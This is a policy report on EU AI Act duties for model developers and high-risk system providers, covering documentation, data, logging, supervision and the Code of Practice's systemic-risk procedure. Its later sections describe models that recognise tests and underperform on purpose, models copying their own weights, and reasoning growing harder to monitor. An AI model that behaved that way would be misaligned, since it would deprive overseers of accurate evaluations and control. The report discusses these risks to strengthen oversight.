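| Information | Authorities (Annex XI) | Downstream providers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, suitable kinds of system, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds and formats of input and output | Yes | Yes, with maximum sizes |
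| Tools and instructions for integrating the model | Yes | Yes, with software versions and links to outside hardware and software |
| Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | No |
| Computing power, training time, energy use | Yes | No |
| For models with systemic risk: evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, fine-tuning, system architecture | Yes | No |

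Annex XII lists the minimum information a developer must give downstream providers. Article 53(1)(b) also requires the developer to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. A company building a medical chatbot could use this requirement to ask how often the model invents drug doses, even though Annex XII doesn't mention test results. The developer can still refuse to reveal trade secrets.

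The Code of Practice's documentation form combines the items in Annexes XI and XII and marks whether each is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Some answers differ by recipient. For example, the AI Office receives the number of parameters to two significant figures, while downstream providers receive only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion, although Annex XII requires the number itself.

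The AI Office receives the file only on request, and national authorities go through the AI Office when they need it for their supervision, for example to check a high-risk system built on another company's model. Signatories to the Code give downstream providers the current information without this procedure and normally answer further questions within 14 days.

Signatories update the form when the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. The Act requires this ten-year retention only from the EU representatives of developers based outside the EU, who must keep a copy of the technical file for authorities. Each version of the form should identify the exact model release it describes. Otherwise, an authority investigating a decision made in 2027 may receive a description of the 2029 model instead of the one that was in use.

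### When a developer also answers for a high-risk system

A model developer may also have the duties for high-risk systems, depending on its product's *intended purpose*. The Act determines this purpose from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising. If a developer's sales video shows its chatbot ranking CVs, the developer can hardly rely on terms of use that forbid using it for hiring decisions.

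Under Article 25(1), a customer can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A change of purpose will probably be the most common case among frontier developers' customers, because a general chatbot can do almost any office task. If a supermarket chain sets up such a chatbot to rank job applicants, it takes on all of a provider's duties, perhaps without realizing it.

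The chatbot's developer is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The Omnibus, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, specifies that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. However, the developer owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the supermarket chain with all of a provider's duties and no right to help under this rule. The exception is fair to a developer that never meant its product for hiring, but it encourages every developer to include that sentence.

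### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Whether data meet this standard always depends on the system's intended purpose, including the people and places it is meant for. For instance, applications for nursing jobs are of little use for a system that screens warehouse applicants, and German applicants may not represent Portuguese ones.

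The provider must also state what it assumes the data measure. If it uses managers' past ratings to identify good employees, the data reflect the managers' opinions as well as the employees' work. The provider must look for bias and gaps in the data and decide how to deal with them. Article 10 specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs. If a tool helps decide who gets hired, and its next version trains on data about the people hired, the new version can reinforce earlier mistakes.

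A representative sample can still contain too few people from a particular group. Suppose a provider tests its tool on 5,000 suitable applicants, of whom 150 (3 per cent) are over 55, the same share as among all applicants. The tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the whole sample and 10 per cent of the older group. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points for the whole sample but 4.8 for the older applicants, so their true rate could be from about 5 to 15 per cent. To reduce that margin to 2 points, the provider needs about 860 older applicants, nearly six times as many. Seeking them out makes the sample less like the applicant pool but more useful for finding bias.

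Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that the provider and deployer can spot risks and monitor its operation. The Act lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification. For a hiring tool, each entry should probably contain the model version, the instructions given to the model, the applicant's score and the recruiter's decision. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks, including a check that any tampering with the logs can be detected.

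Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. If they delete the logs after six months, an applicant who complains in the eighth month after being rejected may find that the evidence is gone. Providers must keep the technical file, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18).

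The quality management system in Article 17 is the set of written procedures a company uses to make sure it complies. Its thirteen elements include data management, testing, record-keeping, incident reporting and a statement of who is responsible for what. Small companies may apply them in proportion to their size, but must still reach the level of protection the Act requires.

Article 72 requires *post-market monitoring*, which means that the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still complies. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical file. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaces that with a requirement to issue guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, but leaves the duties to monitor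 and to have a plan unchanged. The rules for hiring tools start to apply three months after that date, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time to arrange data collection with its customers.

### Training data that the provider can't see

Companies that build on a frontier model will find Article 10 especially hard to comply with, because they haven't seen most of the data behind their products. Annex XII entitles them to a few facts about the data, but they can't tell from those facts whether the data represent, for example, Portuguese warehouse workers.

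The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. A hiring tool built on a frontier model gets nearly all its parameters from the developer's training run, so the definition, read literally, includes the developer's data. The company that builds the tool could still argue that Article 10 covers only the data it uses itself, because the article's criteria apply "whenever such data sets are used". If the company only writes instructions for a finished model, it might also rely on Article 10(6), which limits the criteria to test data when a system's development involves no training of models.

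The literal reading has awkward results. Nobody can sensibly judge whether 15 trillion tokens of web text are "complete" for the purpose of hiring warehouse staff. A model with open training data, such as Olmo 3, would let the company inspect every document but would not solve this problem. Annex VII also requires retraining when an outside assessor finds that a system's training data don't meet the requirements, and a small software firm can't retrain a frontier model. These are good reasons to prefer the narrower reading, but no court has confirmed it.

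The company can also try to get more information by contract. The written agreement under Article 25(4) might cover the developer's own bias tests, the share of each language in the data and any known gaps. The Omnibus allows fines for breaching this duty. But Article 25 doesn't apply to listed uses until December 2027, so for now the company has to rely on Article 53(1)(b). A small firm will also have little power to change a frontier developer's standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could strengthen the small firm's position.

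Developers of open-source models have this duty too, because the exception in Article 25(4) for open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how the duty will work when a company downloads a model without contacting its developer.

Buscemi and colleagues distinguish *controls*, which check processes and documents, from *tests*, which check how a system behaves. If the developer won't share the original training data, a company can't apply controls to it but can still test whether its tool treats similar applicants alike. However, tests usually find only the problems someone thought to look for. In the earlier example of street-trading permits, changing the names on applications didn't reveal that the tool marked down foreign certificates.

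National authorities can see more than the tool's maker can. They have a right to access the data sets used to develop a high-risk system. If an authority can't obtain the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant. These powers may expose a problem after the tool is on sale, but they don't help the maker comply beforehand.

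For now, the safest course is probably to apply Article 10 in full to the company's own data, test the whole tool on people like those it will assess, and record every question put to the model developer and the answers. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, which would be the natural place to settle how far Article 10 applies.

### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

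Suppose a software firm launches a tool in January 2028 that uses a frontier model released in April 2026 to rank job applicants. A supermarket chain uses the tool to hire warehouse staff. Recruitment is a listed use, and because the tool profiles people, the firm can't claim the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

| Duty | Model developer | Tool's maker | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
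| Documentation | Writes the model file and informs the maker | Writes the tool's technical file and instructions for use | Follows the instructions |
| Data | Provides the information and access agreed in writing | Checks its training, validation and test data, including for bias | Ensures that the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Logs | None under Article 12 | Builds the logging function and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls |
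| Quality management | None under Article 17 | Sets up and runs the system | None under Article 17 |
| Human oversight | None under Article 14 | Designs the tool so that people can override it | Assigns trained people with authority to override it |
| Monitoring in use | Helps as agreed in writing | Runs the monitoring plan and corrects faults | Monitors the tool and reports risks |
| Telling people | None towards applicants | Tells the employer about the tool's limits | Informs applicants, affected workers and their representatives |

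The firm assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve a hiring tool before it goes on sale. If the employer were a public hospital, it would also need a fundamental rights impact assessment.

The firm may face its hardest task when the model changes. In March 2029 the developer announces that it will withdraw the version the tool uses. It sends the firm updated information on the replacement, and the firm repeats its accuracy and bias tests. If the firm didn't plan for the change in its original assessment and the new model affects the tool's compliance, the switch counts as a *substantial modification*, and the firm has to assess the tool again. The firm then gives the supermarket chain revised instructions with the new accuracy figures.

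The firm's contract should therefore lock the model version and give the firm several months to test a replacement before the developer withdraws the old version. If the developer changed the model without notice under the same name, the firm's test results would be for a version it was no longer using.

The retention periods also differ. The ten-year period for the model's documentation ends in April 2036, but the firm must keep its own file until January 2038. During the last 21 months, the firm may have to explain a tool whose model is no longer documented anywhere else, so it should keep copies of everything the developer sends.

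### European standards on quality, data and logging

Harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited them in the Official Journal. Delays to these standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Quality management now has a harmonised standard, EN 18286. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from two of the European standards bodies, announced it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

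Existing certificates were not enough to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Neither ISO 9001, the general quality standard, nor ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, covers serious incident reporting or communication with authorities, according to a comparison in a webinar by BSI (2026), the British standards body. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls for data management, but companies can choose which ones to apply. As early as May 2024, the AI Office had signalled that ISO/IEC 42001 only partly matched the Act's requirements, Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

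EN 18286 is for providers of AI systems, so a developer that follows it is not presumed to meet Articles 53 and 55 for its model. Procedures for managing data also do not prove that the data are good enough for Article 10. CEN-CENELEC has been drafting separate standards on data set quality, bias and logging, but these appear to be unfinished.

In the meantime, companies can use other documents on data quality. ETSI has published 18 metrics for it, and trials on real data sets found privacy risks and gender bias (Markovic, 2026, *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*). A tool's maker can apply such metrics to its own data but not to a training set it can't see.

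The Chinese news article *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (Yicai, 2026) reports that European bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, an international standard on training data quality. Chinese experts led the drafting, and the article calls the standard an important technical reference for compliance in more than 30 European countries. Adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity with Article 10, because the Commission would also have to cite the standard.

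Standards bodies' texts can determine what compliance means in practice, and experts from the companies concerned help write them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make these bodies more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Which authority supervises the system

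National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Before the Omnibus, the AI Office could also monitor systems whose provider had developed the underlying model. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems, and of systems whose model was developed by another company in the provider's corporate group. The article also covers AI in the very large online platforms and search engines regulated by the EU's Digital Services Act, whoever made the model.

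The exceptions concern products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by law enforcement bodies, by border authorities, or by financial institutions for their financial services. The European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for systems used by the EU's own institutions.

| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool from the model's developer or its sister company | AI Office |
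| Hiring tool from an independent firm | National authority |
| Chatbot that is part of a very large search engine, on any model | AI Office |
| Developer's own safety system for a power grid | National authority |
| Developer's own research assistant for judges | National authority |
| Medical device that uses the manufacturer's own model | National authority |

National authorities still supervise the employer in both hiring cases, unless it belongs to the provider's group. If the model's developer sells the tool, a complaint about a biased ranking could therefore involve the AI Office for the tool's design and a national authority for the employer's use of it. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

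For AI systems under its exclusive authority, the AI Office can inspect business premises, examine data, and order a company to explain its system or preserve documents. It is also responsible for assessing these systems before release where the Act requires an outside assessment, although approved private bodies carry out the assessments.

The main advantage of this arrangement is that the AI Office can examine a developer's hiring tool and also demand the file on the model behind it. A national authority examining a competitor's tool built on the same model may have to ask the AI Office for that information and accept its view of what is relevant. How well this works depends on the AI Office's capacity. The Omnibus calls for adequate resources and enough permanent technical staff, but it sets no staffing number and leaves funding to the EU's annual budget.

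## Assessing and managing systemic risk from training to withdrawal

A perfectly documented model can still help people do serious harm, so Article 55 of the AI Act adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders and report serious incidents.

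The article doesn't specify how often to test, how much risk is too much or who decides. The Code of Practice specifies some of this in ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

### The framework

A signatory first adopts a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it manages systemic risk across its models. The framework defines levels of risk, called *tiers*, and the safeguards that each requires. It also forecasts when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached, and states whether governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions.

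The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. Because notification can come before the main training run, the framework may have to be in place while the model is still training. During training, the developer runs quick, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance. For a model that needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, it could test after every 3 × 10^24 operations, or four times in the run.

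The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of each version of the framework within five business days. At least once a year after release, the company reviews whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and records any lapses.

### From a list of risks to a decision

Before release the developer carries out a full assessment. It must always examine four risks:

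- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

It then looks for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

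To analyse a risk, the developer combines outside information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, with tests of the model. The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, and they must be at least as skilled at this as the people who might misuse it. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, though the estimate can be as rough as "moderate".

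Data lineage records show whether test questions were in the training data. The Code also calls for developers to check training data for tampering, which they can do with the content hashes stored at intake.

Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict or withdraw the model.

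| Step | What the Code fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during training | That they take place | When, and which tests |
| Identification | Four mandatory risks | Which others count as systemic |
| Estimate | Probability and severity | Numbers or words |
| Acceptance | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where each tier begins and how wide the margin is |
| Safeguards | That they withstand attempts to defeat them | Which ones |
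| Security | Protection against at least insiders and well-equipped criminals | Which further attackers to plan for |

### Safeguards and security of the weights

Safeguards can include filtering training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. The choice depends on how the company distributes the model, since its input and output filters don't cover downloaded copies.

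Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, so the Code also sets a security goal. The company must at least plan for outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure. It must also plan for insiders, including employees, spies and the model itself, which might copy its own weights. A foreign intelligence service is more capable than the outsiders described here, but the company must plan for one if it expects such an attack.

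The Code lists measures such as a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff, and isolated environments for running the model. A company may replace any of them with another measure that achieves the same purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, and those on weight security least of all.

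The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than a model anyone can already download. For other models, it continues until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Monitoring ends when the company takes the model off the market, but a withdrawn model still needs protection if it remains on a server.

### The report to the AI Office

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release. In it, the company explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and how it decided to proceed. It also states the conditions under which this reasoning would fail and it should reconsider its decision.

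The evidence includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The company compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office doesn't approve the model before release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report with the main justification without delay. A model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office sees the test results.

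### What reopens the assessment

After release, the company monitors the model through user feedback, reports of misuse, public forums and privacy-preserving analysis of how the model is used. If the company sells its own chatbot built on the model, it has to monitor the model there too.

The developer must update the Model Report when it has reason to believe that something has seriously weakened its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a major change in how customers use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods. If the developer causes the change, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. For other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do both.

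A company could still make many small changes, none important enough to trigger an update, so the Code adds a second rule. The company must send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months if the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed at all since the last report. It can skip this if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the current model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment.

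### A model that gains tools

In this invented example, a company measures cyber risk with 200 test tasks. A model reaches the second risk tier when it solves 50 per cent of the tasks and the third when it solves 80 per cent. The company applies a safety margin of 15 percentage points, so it acts as if a model has reached these tiers at 35 and 65 per cent. Under its framework, the head of product and the chief risk officer must sign every assessment, and the board's risk committee must sign when the model enters a new tier.

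| Event in 2027 | When the assessment is due | Tasks solved | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: release without tools | Before release | 44 (22%) | Product and risk heads |
| March: new menu in the chatbot | Not needed | Not tested | Nobody |
| 1 June: the model can browse the web and run code | Before the tools go live | 78 (39%) | Both heads and the board committee |
| 1 September: further training on programming | Before the update goes live | 104 (52%) | Product and risk heads |
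| November: researchers publish a better way to test | Within a reasonable time | 132 (66%) | Both heads and the board committee |

The June result is below 50 per cent, but the margin puts the model in the second tier. Without the margin, every customer would have received the new tools. The company instead limits them to customers it has vetted and blocks dangerous requests from everyone else. Its testers then try to get around the block, and the company includes the results in its report to the AI Office. The work has to start in early May to allow 20 business days for testing. The company can reuse its earlier biological tests if it can explain why the new tools don't affect them.

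The September update leaves the model in the same tier, but the company has to test the block again because further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. In November the model is unchanged, but the better test reveals abilities that the earlier one missed, so the company must put the third tier's safeguards in place or restrict access until it has.

The company's own rules require the signatures in the example. The Code requires only that a report has the approvals required by the company's governance procedures. An outsider therefore has to read the framework to learn who could have stopped a release, and the public may see only a summary of it.

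### Outside evaluators

Companies must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment. This is not required if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the company must treat the missing evaluation as a further source of uncertainty.

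After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They can delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases.

Evaluators had less control under the terms one developer described to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They chose their own methods, but the developer's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Under the Code, evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings. Companies must include any available outside reports in their submissions to the AI Office, but evaluators are not obliged to write one.

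Companies also still choose who tests their models. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) later relayed reports that the institute would not be able to test new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. Withholding models from the institute would not in itself breach the Code, which does not name an evaluator that companies must accept.

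The AI Office wants to assess the evaluators that companies choose. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, reports on a workshop with 19 organisations about a planned system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial independence, a difficult issue for any evaluator that depends on fees from a few developers. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) reports that Hungary has proposed a more direct solution, which is to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

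### Responsibility, staff who speak up, and records

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A company that assigns them as follows is presumed to have met this part of the Code:

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or other suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products, who manage the risks their work creates |
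| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate, reporting to the board |

The main safeguard is that the executive who checks the risk is separate from those who want to release the model. But the Code doesn't give the risk officer a veto, so the chief executive can release a model over that officer's objection. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the division of roles as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification, and adds a detailed checklist. Each role also needs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

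The Code's provisions for staff who report concerns are less firm. It lists telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy each year and not retaliating against them only as examples of a healthy risk culture. The EU's whistleblower directive gives firmer protection, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to reports of breaches of the Act. The Code's example of non-retaliation is wider, because it covers any well-founded information about systemic risk that staff give to authorities. An engineer who thinks a safety margin is too thin, for instance, may not know whether that is a breach. The experts who led the drafting had asked the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel, and the office has since launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler.

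Companies must keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also record their key decisions and why they chose a particular method. They don't have to store these records in one place, but they must be able to assemble them when the AI Office asks. In the example, the company would need to show in 2030 why it chose a margin of 15 points and not 5.

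### What the Code added to existing practice

Much of this procedure came from the companies. Since 2023, several had published safety frameworks under names such as responsible scaling policy or preparedness framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislators used these as a source. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the Model Report as basically a system card, which companies already issued with new models. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collected passages that match measures in the Code's third draft from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, but did not judge whether any company complied.

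According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many frameworks included descriptions of possible threats, adversarial testing and tests for dangerous capabilities. Most focused on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and several developers added harmful manipulation only in 2025. The frameworks differed in their tiers, testing frequency, safety margins and the actions developers promised to take once a model crossed a threshold.

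The Code requires every signatory to address manipulation risk and to give the AI Office an unredacted file. Its rules on updates, outside evaluators and a separate risk officer let the AI Office check commitments that a company could once change by editing a web page. A company can still change its framework, but must record how and why in a changelog.

Some companies may be able to use one framework for several laws. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text by the research organisation METR, draws mainly on the Code and also on California's SB 53.

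### How published frameworks compared in 2026

The full Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders can judge only what companies publish. The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, two months before enforcement began. Several of their criticisms concern things the Code requires, though the reviewers did not test compliance with it.

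| Company | Grade for framework | Main criticism or recommendation | Closest requirement in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones | Measurable tiers |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group | Separate risk executive, but without a veto |
| Google DeepMind | C | Unclear which body can halt a release independently of executives | Clear allocation of responsibility |
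| Meta | C- | Needs a way to audit its framework | Internal and, where appropriate, outside assurance |
| xAI | D | No procedure links a crossed threshold to the release decision | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |
| Mistral | F | Should publish a full framework | A framework for the AI Office, and a public summary where necessary |

The entry for xAI is the most serious because the company signed only this chapter of the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If xAI's unpublished framework has the same gap, it falls short of the Code's central rule. Meta refused to sign, so the AI Office has to judge Meta's alternative measures directly under Article 55.

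The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. The Code has no such exception. A company might argue that a risk is acceptable because a rival's model already poses it, but it would have to justify this to the AI Office. The simplified procedure for models no riskier than an existing one also requires detailed knowledge of the existing model.

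The grades call for some caution because the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls. This is a fair point about safeguards, but it doesn't explain why a company would not publish how it assesses risk. Companies may also have improved their documents since June. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in late July how its safety practices align with the Code.

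### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Martino Lena objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over, because companies still decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. In the worked example, a company that set its second tier at 70 per cent could have given the tools to everyone in June. Commercial pressure may push tiers in that direction. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies will discard such policies once they become inconvenient, because investors behind billion-dollar training runs won't accept limits on their returns.

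Defenders of the Code can reply that nobody knows the right threshold. One fixed in law would soon be out of date, and companies might train their models to score just below it. The company must also justify its tiers, and the AI Office can reject an inadequate justification. This reply is more convincing about companies that quietly loosen their rules, since the change would appear in the changelog, than about companies whose rules were lenient from the start. Only the AI Office can compare the unredacted frameworks of all signatories and question a company whose tiers are far higher than the rest. Martino Lena's taxonomy would let the public make part of that comparison by making these choices visible without dictating them.

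### Confidential reports

Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of how testers defeated a filter would help others do the same. But secrecy also leaves the public dependent on the AI Office, which depends largely on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

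The random samples in the Model Report help, but five are too few. If a tenth of a test's transcripts contain an error that makes the model look weaker than it is, five random samhave only a 41 per cent chance of including one. With fifty samples, the chance is more than 99 per cent. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more, and the Office should do so routinely for any test on which a release decision depends.

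### Models that may recognise a test

Every tier depends on test results, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. It could then hide an ability or behave better than in ordinary use. The Code defines this as a form of deception and requires testing methods that minimise it. Where appropriate, evaluators should have access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with few safeguards.

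These checks help only while people can still interpret what they see. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Code tells companies to inform the AI Office if a model's reasoning becomes less legible, and it would be sensible for them to widen their safety margins when that happens.

Monitoring after release provides a second source of evidence, because a model in ordinary use has fewer cues that it is being tested. Monitoring can reveal a tendency to mislead users or misuse tools while the damage is still small. It is a poor substitute for pre-release testing when the risk is something like biological weapons, where the first clear evidence of a hidden ability could be an attack. For such risks, a low test score should carry little weight unless the company can also show that it tried hard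 to detect deliberate underperformance.

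## Monitoring effects on fundamental rights, and the staff and money it takes

A developer that follows the Code of Practice must always assess whether its model could help with a biological attack. It has to assess discrimination or loss of privacy in the same depth only if it concludes that its model creates a systemic risk of that kind. The EU Charter protects privacy and non-discrimination, along with free expression, the rights of the child and many other rights, but it mainly binds public authorities. Companies' duties to respect these rights usually come from other laws, such as the GDPR and the EU's equality directives.

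### From the Act's definition to the Code's list

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but only where the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns this definition into a procedure. The company first lists the possible systemic risks from its model, starting from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. It has to draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Systemic risks go through the full assessment, although for risks to rights the company may use other criteria where measurable risk tiers don't fit.

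The company therefore has to consider fundamental rights but may end up assessing none of them. For example, it could decide that its model discriminates no more than older models, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. The AI Office can challenge that reasoning, because the company must describe in its Model Report how it worked through the list. Harmful manipulation, one of the four mandatory risks, also overlaps with rights because it includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as religion or disability.

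For sexual images, the AI Omnibus has since removed most of the company's discretion. The text in the Official Journal bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose, as well as general image generators that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The safeguards must correct misuse that the provider observes or others report, so the provider of an image generator needs some form of monitoring whatever its risk assessment concludes.

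### The dispute over the third draft

The Code's treatment of rights changed several times during drafting. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) traces the first three versions.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Threats to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | A systemic risk | Large-scale disinformation is a systemic risk |
| Second draft | A systemic risk | Large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, is a systemic risk |
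| Third draft, March 2025 | "For potential consideration" | "For potential consideration", but harmful manipulation is mandatory |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The company must consider it, and assess it fully if it is systemic | The same, and harmful manipulation remains mandatory |

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required companies to assess risks beyond the mandatory four only if those risks were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. In a letter that Meyer published, members of the European Parliament and a former Spanish minister who had negotiated the Act objected that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement.

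The drafters' stated reason was that other parts of the AI Act and other laws deal with these risks better. They named the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies. This argument has some merit. A model's developer doesn't know who will apply for a job at a supermarket, but the firm that turns the model into a hiring tool can test it on people like those applicants.

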